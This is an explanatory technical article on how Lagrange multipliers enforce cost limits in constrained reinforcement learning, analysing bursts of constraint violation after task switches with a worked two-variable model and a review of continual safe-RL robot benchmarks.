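# Lagrange multipliers and bursts of constraint violation when a reinforcement-learning agent changes task

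## How a Lagrange multiplier holds an agent to a cost limit

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Often it must also limit something unwanted. A robot should move fast without hitting people or damaging its joints, and an advertising system should win good placements without overspending the day's budget. Safe reinforcement learning measures the unwanted quantity separately, as a cost, and keeps it under a limit. A common method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. Training raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. According to *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026), almost every deployed constrained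 learner uses this kind of loop, from safety benchmarks to the software that paces advertising budgets.

The right weight depends on the task, which can change when, for example, a robot loses a leg, gets a new goal, or moves to a different floor. For a while afterwards, the agent trains under a weight that suited the old task and may repeatedly exceed its cost limit.

### The constrained problem

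Take a warehouse robot that earns reward for fast deliveries and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it bumps into a shelf. Its owner accepts 25 bumps per shift on average. The standard description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the situations the robot can be in, the actions open to it, the dynamics (how one situation leads to the next), a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. A policy π is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Write J(π) for the total reward the policy earns in an average episode, here a shift, and J_C(π) for the total cost it incurs. The task is then to

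maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The argument also holds for published versions, which usually discount rewards and costs later in the episode and allow several costs, each with its own limit.

The limit applies to an average, so a robot that bumps 10 times on four shifts out of five and 80 times on the fifth satisfies it with an average of 24. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that the agent must never violate. The limit is also a threshold rather than a second goal, so a robot that already averages 20 bumps gets no credit for getting down to 10.

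### The penalty and its update

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant that the policy can't affect. Maximising L is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, the original reward minus λ times the cost, and any standard algorithm can do it. The multiplier sets the penalty for each bump. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, at λ = 4 each bump cancels four units of delivery reward, and if λ is high enough the robot does best by standing still.

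It is hard to guess the right multiplier in advance. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed multipliers on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs when the multiplier was 1, but when it was 5, the robot kept costs low and never learned to earn any reward.

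Dual ascent replaces the guess with a measurement. After each batch of episodes, training compares the average cost with the limit and moves the multiplier by

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a batch that averages 40 bumps raises λ by 0.15, and a batch that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05. The floor at zero matters because a negative λ would pay the robot for hitting shelves. The policy meanwhile keeps learning under the current λ, and the two updates side by side make up primal-dual training (the policy is the primal variable, the multiplier the dual one).

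With a fixed penalty, an agent settles at some compromise between reward and cost. A Lagrange multiplier instead accumulates violation, so the penalty keeps growing until the agent meets the constraint. *SAMBAR* (2026), a method for teaching robot models new skills without losing old ones, uses a multiplier for this reason. The accumulation makes the multiplier work within one task, but it causes trouble when the task changes, because the accumulated value reflects violations in the previous task.

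Even within one task, primal-dual training guarantees a constraint-satisfying policy only at convergence, as Achiam and colleagues point out. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add that the convergence proofs rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may exceed the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. They state the stricter goal that J_C(π) ≤ d for every policy during training.

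Sometimes the individual policies never settle. In one experiment in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multipliers kept rising and falling, and the agent kept switching policies in response. Its behaviour met the constraints on average over the whole run, but stopping at an arbitrary point would not have guaranteed a near-optimal policy. This may not matter much in a simulator, where bumps damage nothing, but it matters for a robot that learns on the warehouse floor, where the bumps are real.

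### Why the right price belongs to a task

Let R(C) be the highest return any policy can reach at an average cost of C. Facing a price λ, a fully trained agent picks the cost that maximises R(C) − λC, which is the point where the slope of R equals λ. For the agent to stop exactly at the limit, the price has to equal the slope there:

λ* = R′(d).

The optimal multiplier λ* measures how much more reward the agent could get if the cost limit were raised by one unit. Economists call this a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that searches knowledge graphs under budgets for time and text. It states that each budget's optimal multiplier is likewise the gain in answer accuracy from relaxing that budget by one unit.

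The optimal multiplier is the slope at the cost limit, so it depends on the reward, the dynamics and how the designer counts cost, as well as on the limit itself. Suppose the warehouse robot's best attainable return is R(C) = 40√C, where C is the number of bumps allowed. The slope is 20/√C, so at a limit of 25 bumps the optimal multiplier is 4. The cases that follow each change one part of this example.

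| Change to the task | New λ* | Bumps per shift from the old policy, at once | Bumps per shift after full training with λ still at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (limit 25) | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Deliveries earn twice the reward (limit 25) | 8 | 25 | 100 |
| Slippery floor: every way of driving causes four times the bumps (limit 25) | 2 | 100 | 6.25 |
| Owner cuts the limit to 4 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

When deliveries earn double, the right multiplier λ* also doubles because each allowed bump now brings twice as much reward, even though the floor, the robot and the safety rule haven't changed. On the slippery floor, λ* falls even though the warehouse is more dangerous, because each allowed bump now allows less speed than before. If the curve R were much steeper at low cost, λ* would rise instead. Counting each bump as four would have exactly the same effect as the slippery floor, with no physical change.

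Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal multiplier varied strongly with the task and the cost limit. They traced the return-cost curve for each of eight simulated robot tasks by training policies under 25 fixed multipliers. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested multiplier that let agents keep most of their return ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments.

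Reading λ* as the reward gained per extra unit of cost allowed works only if the curve of reward against cost flattens as cost grows. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-variable problem with the wrong curvature, in which every fixed weight below 1 leads to a violation, every weight above 1 leads to needless caution, and no weight brings the cost exactly to the limit. For constrained Markov decision processes, however, theory shows that the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. A neural network trained on samples may not behave as the theory predicts, so λ* is a good description of many tasks but may not exist for every task.

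### Two causes of violation after a switch

In the table, the old policy causes 100 bumps on its first shift on the slippery floor. The multiplier does not affect this number, because it changes behaviour only through later learning. The first shift goes the same way whether λ is 2, 4 or 400. A λ of 4 is already higher than the new task needs, but dual ascent will still raise it, because the update depends on the measured cost, which is far over the limit.

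There is some evidence that this cause can produce a burst on its own. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), proposed by Achiam and colleagues, computes its multipliers from scratch at every update, so it doesn't carry an outdated value from one task to the next. Coursey and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot arm, first to close a faucet and then to push a button, with a coffee mug in the way and a cost for tilting the mug. Costs spiked when the button task began and again when the arm returned to it later. A burst of violations can therefore happen without an outdated multiplier. The result does not show how much of the spike came from the first episodes and how much from learning the new goal, and it cannot show how much an outdated multiplier would have added.

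Doubling the reward produces the opposite pattern. The old policy still causes 25 bumps, so the first shift looks fine. But with λ still at 4, driving faster now earns the agent more reward after the penalty. As it learns this, its policy drifts towards 100 bumps per shift, and dual ascent has to raise λ from 4 to 8 to bring it back. The delay before λ reaches 8 is the dual lag, and during it the agent is training towards the wrong target.

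Achiam and colleagues observed something similar without a task switch. Under ordinary dual ascent, their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost spiked. The environment, the cost function and the limit had not changed, so the natural explanation is that running increased the multiplier the robot needed faster than dual ascent could raise the actual one.

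In most real task switches the two causes will overlap. Knowing λ* exactly would not entirely remove the second, because λ* is the right multiplier for a policy that has finished learning, and a half-trained policy may need a larger one. Stooke and colleagues note that λ can move away from the optimum even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

### What to do with the multiplier at the switch

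Carry-over starts the new task with the old task's final λ, so it doesn't need to detect that the task has changed. It works well if the two tasks need similar values of λ, but otherwise the starting value can be too high or too low. A robot that goes from the double-reward task back to the original one starts with a λ of 8 when it needs 4, and while λ stays at 8, the robot trains towards 6.25 bumps and half the return it could have had.

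Reset returns λ to a fixed starting value, usually zero or close to it. Ramirez and colleagues describe zero as the starting point that assumes no trade-off in advance; any other value is a guess, although the updates can correct it. Achiam and colleagues consider zero sensible when the initial policy already meets the constraint, as is often the case for an untrained robot that barely moves. A skilled robot starting a new task may violate the constraint, and a reset removes its penalty when it is capable of doing damage.

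A warm start sets the initial λ close to the new task's optimum, so it needs an estimate of that optimum. Starting with a high λ is a poor substitute. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1000 in their simplest environments, the agent met the constraint but could lose a substantial amount of return. They also doubt that a high starting value gives lasting protection, because λ can fall before the agent discovers a new skill that incurs high cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, likewise warns that a large initial value risks low reward and a small one risks violations.

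A system that can identify its current task can store a separate multiplier λ for each task and reuse it when that task returns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to agents with different spending budgets. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent exceeds that budget more often than the target rate and falls when it does so less often.

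## A task switch worked through in a two-variable model

A model with one policy parameter and one multiplier can be solved by hand and used to compare carry-over, reset and warm start numerically. The policy parameter θ is the speed at which the warehouse robot drives. The robot's reward is pθ − θ²/2, where p is the value of speed in the current task. Its cost is θ, and the cost limit is 0.3. Without a penalty, the robot would settle at θ = p. The slope of the reward at the limit is p − 0.3, so the optimal multiplier is λ* = p − 0.3.

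In task A, p = 1 and λ* = 0.7. In task B, p = 2 and λ* = 1.7. When the task switches from A to B, the robot is still driving at 0.3, exactly at the limit, so any violation that follows comes from the outdated multiplier. Baelde used task A, with an added periodic disturbance, to test his theory on a neural-network agent.

Both variables change at every step:

θ_new = θ + η(p − θ − λ)

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(θ − 0.3))

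The bracket in the first line is the slope of the penalised reward, so the policy moves towards the speed that maximises that reward at the current λ. The second line is dual ascent. The policy's step size is η and the multiplier's is α, although the update rule introduced earlier used η for the multiplier. The step-size ratio is r = α/η.

### Why the policy and the multiplier oscillate

Write x = θ − 0.3 for the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and y = λ − λ* for the error in the multiplier. If the steps are small, they behave almost like continuous motion:

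x′ = −η(x + y)

y′ = αx

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second eliminates y:

x″ + ηx′ + ηαx = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The spring term, ηα, comes from the multiplier, which pushes the cost back towards the limit. The friction term, η, comes from the curvature of the reward.

Baelde gives the general version, with a for the curvature of the objective and c for the change in cost per unit of θ. The equation becomes x″ + ηa x′ + ηαc² x = 0, and two quantities describe its behaviour:

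frequency = c√(ηα) radians per step

ζ = (a/2c)√(η/α)

The damping ratio ζ compares friction with stiffness. When ζ is below 1, the weight swings back and forth past its resting point, and the swings die out more slowly the smaller ζ is. When ζ is 1 or more, the weight returns without swinging. Rearranging ζ < 1 gives the condition for oscillation, r > a²/4c². In the robot's case a and c are both 1, so the policy and multiplier oscillate when the multiplier's step size is more than a quarter of the policy's.

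The default settings in common software are far above that threshold. Baelde found ratios of 117, 117 and 167 in the default step sizes of three widely used code libraries. These are upper bounds because the libraries take many policy steps for each multiplier step. The threshold also depends on how a task scales its rewards and costs. Still, the convergence proofs mentioned earlier require a ratio well below 1. Practitioners have a reason to ignore that requirement, as the slow multiplier example below shows.

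### The switch under carry-over

This example uses η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, which give r = 100 and ζ = 0.05. Baelde studies periodic changes rather than a single switch, so the numbers below are a new calculation from the continuous equation.

Under carry-over, task B starts with θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7, a multiplier that is 1 too low. The solution is

x = 0.1 e^(−0.0005t) sin(0.01t),

to within rounding. The robot speeds up, and the cost peaks at 0.393 near step 152, which is 0.093 over the limit. By then λ has climbed to 1.61. It reaches the correct value of 1.7 at about step 162, so the dual lag is 162 steps.

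The cost is still well above the limit at that point, so dual ascent keeps raising λ until the cost returns to 0.3, near step 315. By then λ is about 2.55, roughly 50% higher than it should be. The robot now slows down too much, and its cost drops to about 0.22. This makes λ fall too far, to 0.97, and a second burst peaks at 0.068 over the limit near step 780. The eighth burst, after more than 4,500 steps, still peaks at slightly more than 0.01 over the limit.

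*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cycle of too little and too much caution in general terms. In the model, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot and identified it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error.

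The total over-limit cost across all the bursts is about 69. The first burst contributes 18.5, the second 13.5, and each later one 73% as much as the one before.

Running the two updates step by step, as Baelde writes them, gives a total about a tenth higher. His policy update uses the multiplier from before the current update, and this delay reduces the damping by a fraction α, here 10%. Updating λ first and using the new value in the policy update, as Sohrabi and colleagues do, removes nearly all of the difference.

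### A floor under the total

Some of that 69 was unavoidable. Under dual ascent λ rises only on updates where the cost is over the limit, and then by exactly α times the excess. So at every update

λ_new − λ_old ≤ α · max(0, cost − limit),

and adding this up over the whole run gives

total over-limit cost ≥ (final λ − starting λ)/α.

Raising the multiplier from 0.7 to 1.7 with α = 0.1 therefore requires an accumulated violation of at least 10, however well the policy learns. In general, each unit of increase requires at least 1/α. This bound follows from the plain multiplier update alone, whatever the reward, the policy or the number of parameters, so it also holds for a large neural network.

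The other 59 comes from overshoot. In the model, the net violation, which lets updates under the limit cancel updates over it, is exactly 10 as long as λ never reaches zero. The robot accumulates 69 over the limit and 59 under it. An engineer who watched only the running average would see the same 10 with or without the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring their agents on the total over-limit cost, which sums only the excesses.

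Whether the floor applies to a real system depends on its software. It applies to FSRL, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, because FSRL adds up the violations directly. The default weight on the accumulated sum is 0.0005, so permanently raising λ by 1 takes at least 2,000 units of over-limit cost. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 50 per update, that is 80 updates.

According to its documentation, SafePO, another library, updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and carries some momentum from one step to the next. The argument fails here for two reasons. First, with SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, a steady violation raises λ by about 0.035 per update whether the excess is 0.01 or 25, so an increase of 1 takes about 29 updates and may involve very little total violation. Second, momentum can keep raising λ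 after the cost has dropped below the limit.

OmniSafe's documentation gives the plain update formula, but its source code updates λ with whichever optimiser is set in the configuration, so a user has to check that setting before relying on the floor.

Adam may escape the floor, but it doesn't stop the oscillation. Sohrabi and colleagues compared several optimisers on a small classification problem whose correct multipliers are known, tuning each optimiser to get as close as possible to those values. Adam and the standard momentum methods kept oscillating. Only the team's own controller, which adds a proportional term, settled on the correct values.

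### Resetting the multiplier, or slowing it down

Resetting the multiplier to zero means it starts task B 1.7 too low instead of 1 too low. The equation is linear, so the first peak, the total and the floor all grow in proportion. The first peak is 0.158 over the limit, the total is about 117, and the floor is 17. When the new task needs a higher multiplier, a reset discards the increase that earlier violations produced.

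Sohrabi and colleagues discuss a more drastic measure than the reset, called a dual restart, which returns λ to zero whenever the agent is strictly under its limit. It is meant to prevent needless caution, but in the model it would make the bursts recur indefinitely. After the first burst, the cost falls below 0.3, λ drops from 2.55 to 0, and the robot speeds up again. A new burst follows about every 315 steps, peaking at 0.158 and adding about 32 to the total. A restart makes sense only if the agent would respect the limit without any penalty, and Sohrabi and colleagues warn that a momentary dip under the limit can be mistaken for this.

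The oscillation disappears if the multiplier is slow enough. With α = 0.00025, the ratio r is exactly 1/4 and ζ is 1. Under carry-over, the robot's cost rises once, then returns to the limit without falling below it. Overshoot adds no violation, so the total equals the floor, but the floor is now 1/0.00025 = 4,000. The cost peaks at step 2,000, at 0.74 over the limit, which is more than three times what the robot is allowed.

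Practitioners favor a fast multiplier because, as Baelde notes, a slow one leaves the constraint violated for a long time. A smooth cost curve after a task switch can therefore be a bad sign. The slow multiplier produces a single smooth hump, but its over-limit cost is nearly sixty times that of the fast one.

### Adding a proportional term

Dual ascent reacts only to accumulated violation. Stooke and colleagues proposed letting λ react to the current violation as well:

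λ = I + K(θ − 0.3),

where I is the accumulated part, updated exactly as λ was before, and K is the proportional gain. In the model this changes one term of the equation:

x″ + η(1 + K)x′ + ηαx = 0

The friction grows by a factor of 1 + K and the spring stays the same, so the damping ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.05(1 + K). When the cost is over the limit and falling, the proportional part of λ shrinks with it, so the penalty is already decreasing by the time the cost returns to 0.3.

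The table compares the switch from task A to task B under each setting, with η = 0.001 throughout.

| Start of task B | α | Gain K | First peak over the limit | Total over-limit cost | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 0.1 | 0 | 0.093 | 69 | 10 |
| Reset to zero | 0.1 | 0 | 0.158 | 117 | 17 |
| Carry-over, slow multiplier | 0.00025 | 0 | 0.74 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Carry-over, faster multiplier | 0.4 | 0 | 0.048 | 33 | 2.5 |
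| Carry-over | 0.1 | 1 | 0.086 | 37 | 10 |
| Carry-over | 0.1 | 9 | 0.055 | 12 | 10 |
| Carry-over | 0.1 | 19 | 0.037 | 10 | 10 |

A gain of 1 nearly halves the total, although it barely lowers the first peak. Most of the reduction comes from the later bursts, which die out much faster. At a gain of 9 the later bursts are almost gone, and at 19 the damping ratio reaches 1 and the total equals the floor.

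No gain brings the total violation below 10. The proportional part is zero when the cost is exactly at the limit, so I alone must eventually supply the full 1.7, and I rises only through violations. Stooke and colleagues keep the accumulated term in their controller for the same reason, because without it some violation would remain at convergence. A gain above 19 only changes the shape of the burst. At K = 99 the peak is less than 0.01 over the limit, but the excess takes thousands of steps to fade and still adds up to 10. That may be a good trade for a robot arm that tolerates slight overloads and breaks under large ones, but it doesn't help if every unit of cost does the same harm.

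The proportional term can also be seen as a quadratic penalty. It adds −K(θ − 0.3) to the slope that the policy follows, just as subtracting (K/2)(θ − 0.3)² from the reward would. Adding such a penalty to the Lagrangian is a classical technique from the 1960s and 1970s called the augmented Lagrangian method. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that using a proportional term and using the augmented Lagrangian method produce identical policies for equality constraints when the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. For limits of the kind used here, they prove that the two methods converge to the same set of solutions.

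The equivalence also reveals a drawback of a large gain. It makes the objective very steep in the direction that changes the cost, but no steeper in other directions. A step size small enough for the steep direction may then be too small for the others, which slows learning. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien call this ill-conditioning and show that it limits how far the gain can usefully be raised. The model doesn't show this drawback at a gain of 19 because it has only one parameter, so there are no other directions in which learning could slow down.

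Stooke and colleagues also use a derivative term, which raises λ while the cost is increasing. In the model it acts like extra mass on the spring. With K = 0, a derivative gain of 500 slows the first rise and lowers the first peak from 0.093 to 0.077, but the extra mass also makes the oscillation take longer to settle, so the derivative term alone doesn't stop the repeated bursts. It can't lower the floor either, because it vanishes once the cost stops changing. It works best when added to the proportional term.

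### Lowering the floor itself

The floor is (final λ − starting λ)/α, so only a larger α or a better starting value will reduce it.

Raising α to 0.4 cuts the floor to 2.5. The bursts become half as high and twice as frequent, and the total falls from 69 to about 33. The reduction could be larger with the same proportional term as before. If both variables update simultaneously, however, more damping is lost as α increases, and the step-by-step total at α = 0.4 is about 54 instead of 33. Baelde's stability condition for simultaneous updates is αc² < a. At α = 1 the robot's bursts would never die out, although updating λ first avoids this problem.

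A warm start at exactly 1.7 removes the violation, since the robot is already at the limit and now faces the right penalty. An imperfect estimate still helps in proportion to its accuracy; for example, starting at 1.5 gives a total violation of about 14.

Guessing λ too high, rather than too low, helps much only if the loop has enough damping. With plain dual ascent, the choice makes little difference. Starting at 1.9 makes the robot too cautious at first, but λ then falls below 1.7 and the bursts begin anyway, for a total violation of about 12. With a proportional gain of 9, the total is 2.4 for a starting guess of 1.5 and only 0.4 for 1.9.

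How to set the starting value of λ depends on the software. FSRL recalculates λ at every update from a stored sum of violations, which always starts at zero in a new controller. If an engineer set λ to 1.7 directly, the next update would overwrite it. They would have to set the stored sum to 1.7 divided by the weight on that sum. Saving the controller's state and loading it for the new task is equivalent to carrying λ over.

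### Switching to an easier task

Suppose instead that the value of speed falls from 1 to 0.8. The optimal multiplier drops from 0.7 to 0.5, so a multiplier carried over from the old task starts 0.2 too high. The floor is zero because λ does not have to rise.

The robot first slows to 0.28 near step 152 and loses about 5% of its reward at the worst point. λ falls past 0.5 to about 0.33 before the first burst begins. The total over-limit cost is about 12, all from overshoot. Resetting λ to zero starts it 0.5 too low and gives a total of about 34. So even when the old multiplier is too strict, carrying it over causes about a third as much violation as a reset, but the agent loses some reward at the start.

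The advantage of carry-over shrinks as the drop gets larger. When the robot switches back from task B to task A, it begins with λ = 1.7 but needs only 0.7. It slows to about 0.21 and at worst loses roughly a quarter of its reward. Meanwhile, λ falls to zero and stays there until the robot is back at 0.3. From then on, carry-over behaves identically to a reset, and both methods end with the same total of about 48.

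With plain dual ascent and a policy that starts exactly at the limit, carrying over the old multiplier never produces more total violation than resetting it to zero. The only reason to reset is therefore to avoid losing reward while an overly strict multiplier comes down. That loss can be serious, for instance when the old multiplier is so high that the agent almost stops moving and learns nothing about its new task.

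### What the model leaves out

Real agents estimate their cost from a limited number of episodes. Any error in the estimate moves λ by α times that error, so a larger α makes λ respond faster but also makes it noisier. The floor applies to the measured cost, so a run of unlucky batches can raise λ a little while the true cost is under the limit. Noise also makes individual runs differ from the average. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 25, using a multiplier with a proportional term. Over ten runs, the final cost averaged 24.85, just under the limit, but the standard deviation was 8.39, so an operator with a single robot could not count on compliance.

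Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise but adds a delay. In Baelde's neural-network version of task A, the multiplier responded to the average cost of the last ten steps. This averaging cut the damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034, so bursts in such an agent would die out about half as fast.

A neural-network policy also has thousands or millions of parameters instead of one. Baelde's formulas are exact for a single parameter, or when the direction that changes the cost aligns with the curvature of the objective in a particular way. Otherwise a and c are approximations, and he has no bound on the error. The peak heights and damping ratios above are therefore best read as a guide to what raises or lowers them.

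The most important omission is an immediate jump in cost, like the one on the slippery floor. Suppose that task A stays the same but every speed suddenly costs 0.1 more. The optimal multiplier rises only from 0.7 to 0.8. With α = 0.1 and no proportional term, carrying over the old multiplier gives a total of about 64.4, and starting at 0.8 gives about 63.7. Keeping λ fixed at 0.8 removes the bursts, but the robot slows down so gradually that the total comes to 100.

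## Robots that change task or lose a limb during training

The two-variable model starts each new task with the robot exactly at its limit, so all the violation comes from the multiplier. In most task switches, the robot's unfamiliarity with the new task can also cause violations. Coursey and colleagues subjected simulated robots to a series of abrupt changes but kept the safety rule the same. Some of their methods learn a Lagrange multiplier and others have none, so comparing them helps separate the effect of an outdated multiplier from the effect of an unfamiliar task.

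### Missing legs and a coffee mug

Two of the three benchmarks use simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it exceeds a speed limit, which is 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant. Every million steps, the experimenters remove or restore limbs. HalfCheetah loses its front or back leg, and Ant loses both front legs or both back legs. The conditions follow this order: intact, no back, intact, no front, no back, intact, no front, intact.

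The damage is deliberately severe because Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, found when piloting these two benchmarks that a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as a different mass or friction. A HalfCheetah without its back leg, however, has to crawl instead of walk.

In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step. Episodes last 500 steps and continue after the mug falls, so knocking it over early can bring an episode's total cost to almost 45,000.

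The experimenters assume that the agent knows when its task changes, so they could have used a reset or a warm start. They set the cost limit to 25 in all three benchmarks and ran each method with five random seeds.

### Costs, rewards and forgetting

Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far one update can move the policy. CPO builds on a related algorithm. Plain PPO ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier that it adjusts gradually, and a PID version also reacts to the current violation and its rate of change. Safe EWC, the team's method, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and never changes that weight.

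| Benchmark | Method | Total cost | Final reward or success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,368.4 | 2,078.8 | 0.242 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 830.6 | 1,553.5 | 0.284 |
| | PPO with PID | 576.5 | 1,487.8 | 0.242 |
| | CPO | 495.5 | 1,536.3 | 0.588 |
| | Safe EWC | 393.1 | 1,631.3 | 0.180 |
| Ant | PPO | 9,181.0 | 3,282.1 | 0.022 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,009.7 | 2,676.4 | 0.001 |
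| | PPO with PID | 800.6 | 2,688.8 | 0.013 |
| | CPO | 886.4 | 2,708.7 | 0.303 |
| | Safe EWC | 312.4 | 2,689.9 | 0.051 |
| Safe Continual World | PPO | 112,210 | 89% | 0.440 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 55,758 | 12% | 0.025 |
| | PPO with PID | 18,057 | 1% | −0.618 |
| | CPO | 68,818 | 85% | 0.560 |
| | Safe EWC | 25,014 | 14% | 0.070 |

Total cost is the sum of the costs logged during a visit to a task, averaged over visits, tasks and seeds. Forgetting is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of the improvement that training had produced.

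Unlike the total over-limit cost in the model, the total cost here also includes cost that the limit allows. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and CPO are all allowed a cost of up to 25 per episode, whereas Safe EWC penalizes every unit of cost. Its lower totals on the running tasks therefore do not show that the other methods broke the limit more often.

Plain PPO's total cost per visit was about 20,000 on the intact HalfCheetah, but only about 900 without the front leg and 1,200 without the back leg, presumably because a damaged robot seldom runs fast enough to break the speed limit. The optimal multiplier is therefore probably much lower, perhaps zero, while the robot is damaged, and higher again after a repair. If so, dual lag should cause most of its harm after repairs.

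PPO-Lagrangian had the highest total cost of the four safe methods on the intact HalfCheetah, at 1,611, compared with 1,075 for the PID version, 832 for CPO and 433 for Safe EWC. Dual lag would produce a gap like this, but the evidence is weak. The totals include the first million steps, when the robot was learning to run from scratch. PPO-Lagrangian's results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 591, and CPO used a network four times as wide. The gap was smaller on the intact Ant, with totals of 1,019 for PPO-Lagrangian, 874 for CPO and 842 for the PID version.

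### Violations rise at task onset without an outdated multiplier

Coursey and colleagues compare cost curves over training for CPO, Safe EWC and PPO+EWC, which is Safe EWC without the cost penalty. All three methods violate the safety rule more at the start of a task, although the rule itself never changes. Dual lag plays no part in these violations because none of the methods has a multiplier that could be out of date. PPO+EWC ignores cost, Safe EWC gives it a constant weight, and CPO recalculates its multipliers at each policy update.

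In the clearest example, CPO's cost spiked at the start of both visits to the button task. The second visit began six million steps after the first, and both times the arm had just been closing the faucet.

The team concludes that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. This explains the second spike better than the first, because at the first spike the arm has not yet learned a safe way to push the button that it could forget. Both spikes could instead occur because the arm still has a policy for reaching the faucet when it switches to the button, so its first attempts run into the mug.

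The spikes look less important next to the totals for each task. CPO's total for an average visit to the button task was 8,388, including the spike, compared with 106,108 for the faucet task and 91,957 for the drawer task. Safe EWC had no comparable spike when the button task began, but its total for that task was 42,172, five times CPO's. A graph of only the moments around a switch can therefore make the method with the higher total look safer.

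PPO-Lagrangian did even worse on the button task, with a total cost of 121,709 and a success rate of 28%. Plain PPO, which doesn't account for the mug, had a total cost of only 4,296 and succeeded every time. An arm that has learned a direct route to the button may miss the mug, while a clumsy arm that knocks it over early incurs cost for the rest of the episode. In that case, learning the task well protects the mug better than a high penalty does. The totals also depend heavily on a few bad episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation on this task was 146,814, larger than its mean.

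According to Coursey and colleagues, the other safe methods did not forget safety as drastically as CPO. These include PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version, the only two methods in the study that could suffer from dual lag. But they succeeded at only 12% and 1% of their attempts in Safe Continual World, respectively. Because the arm never learned its first task properly, we can't tell from these results how much an outdated multiplier would harm a skilled one.

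### A fixed penalty as a comparison without lag

Safe EWC combines a fixed cost penalty with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for reducing forgetting. After each task, EWC estimates how strongly each weight in the neural network affected the agent's choice of actions. In later tasks it adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

extra loss = (k/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the earlier task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The cost penalty is separate and changes the reward itself, from r to r − 5c, where c is the cost of the step.

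The 5 comes from the pilot, where the team divided PPO+EWC's highest reward on the running tasks by its highest cost so that reward and cost would matter about equally. The pilot compared only CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC, so it didn't test a learned multiplier either. On the intact HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had a higher cost than CPO at first but a lower one by the fourth visit. The later study is only partly independent of the pilot, because CPO's results for Ant are identical in the two papers.

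The team used the same penalty of 5 for the robot arm, where cost has a different scale. A running robot loses 5 units of reward for each step above the speed limit, but the arm loses 450 for each step that the mug lies on the table. This may be why Safe EWC succeeded at only 14% of its attempts. Coursey and colleagues warn that changing the reward can interfere with learning in complex tasks whose designers tuned the reward carefully. A fixed penalty avoids the lag of a changing multiplier, but it isn't corrected when it is wrong for a task.

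The study cannot show how much of Safe EWC's low cost comes from the fixed penalty, because the team did not test plain PPO with the same penalty. On HalfCheetah, adding the penalty to PPO+EWC cut the total cost from 6,422.6 to 393.1, so the penalty clearly matters. The lack of a spike at the button task could come from the fixed penalty, the weights that EWC protects, or the low success rate.

In another test, the team moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the total cost went back up to 6,422.6. The team suggests that the cost term was too weak compared with the other terms. The reward, the forgetting score and the standard deviations also match those of PPO+EWC exactly, so the moved penalty probably had no effect. That would happen if the code added the measured cost to the loss as a plain number, because a number that does not depend on the policy's weights does not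 affect how training updates them.

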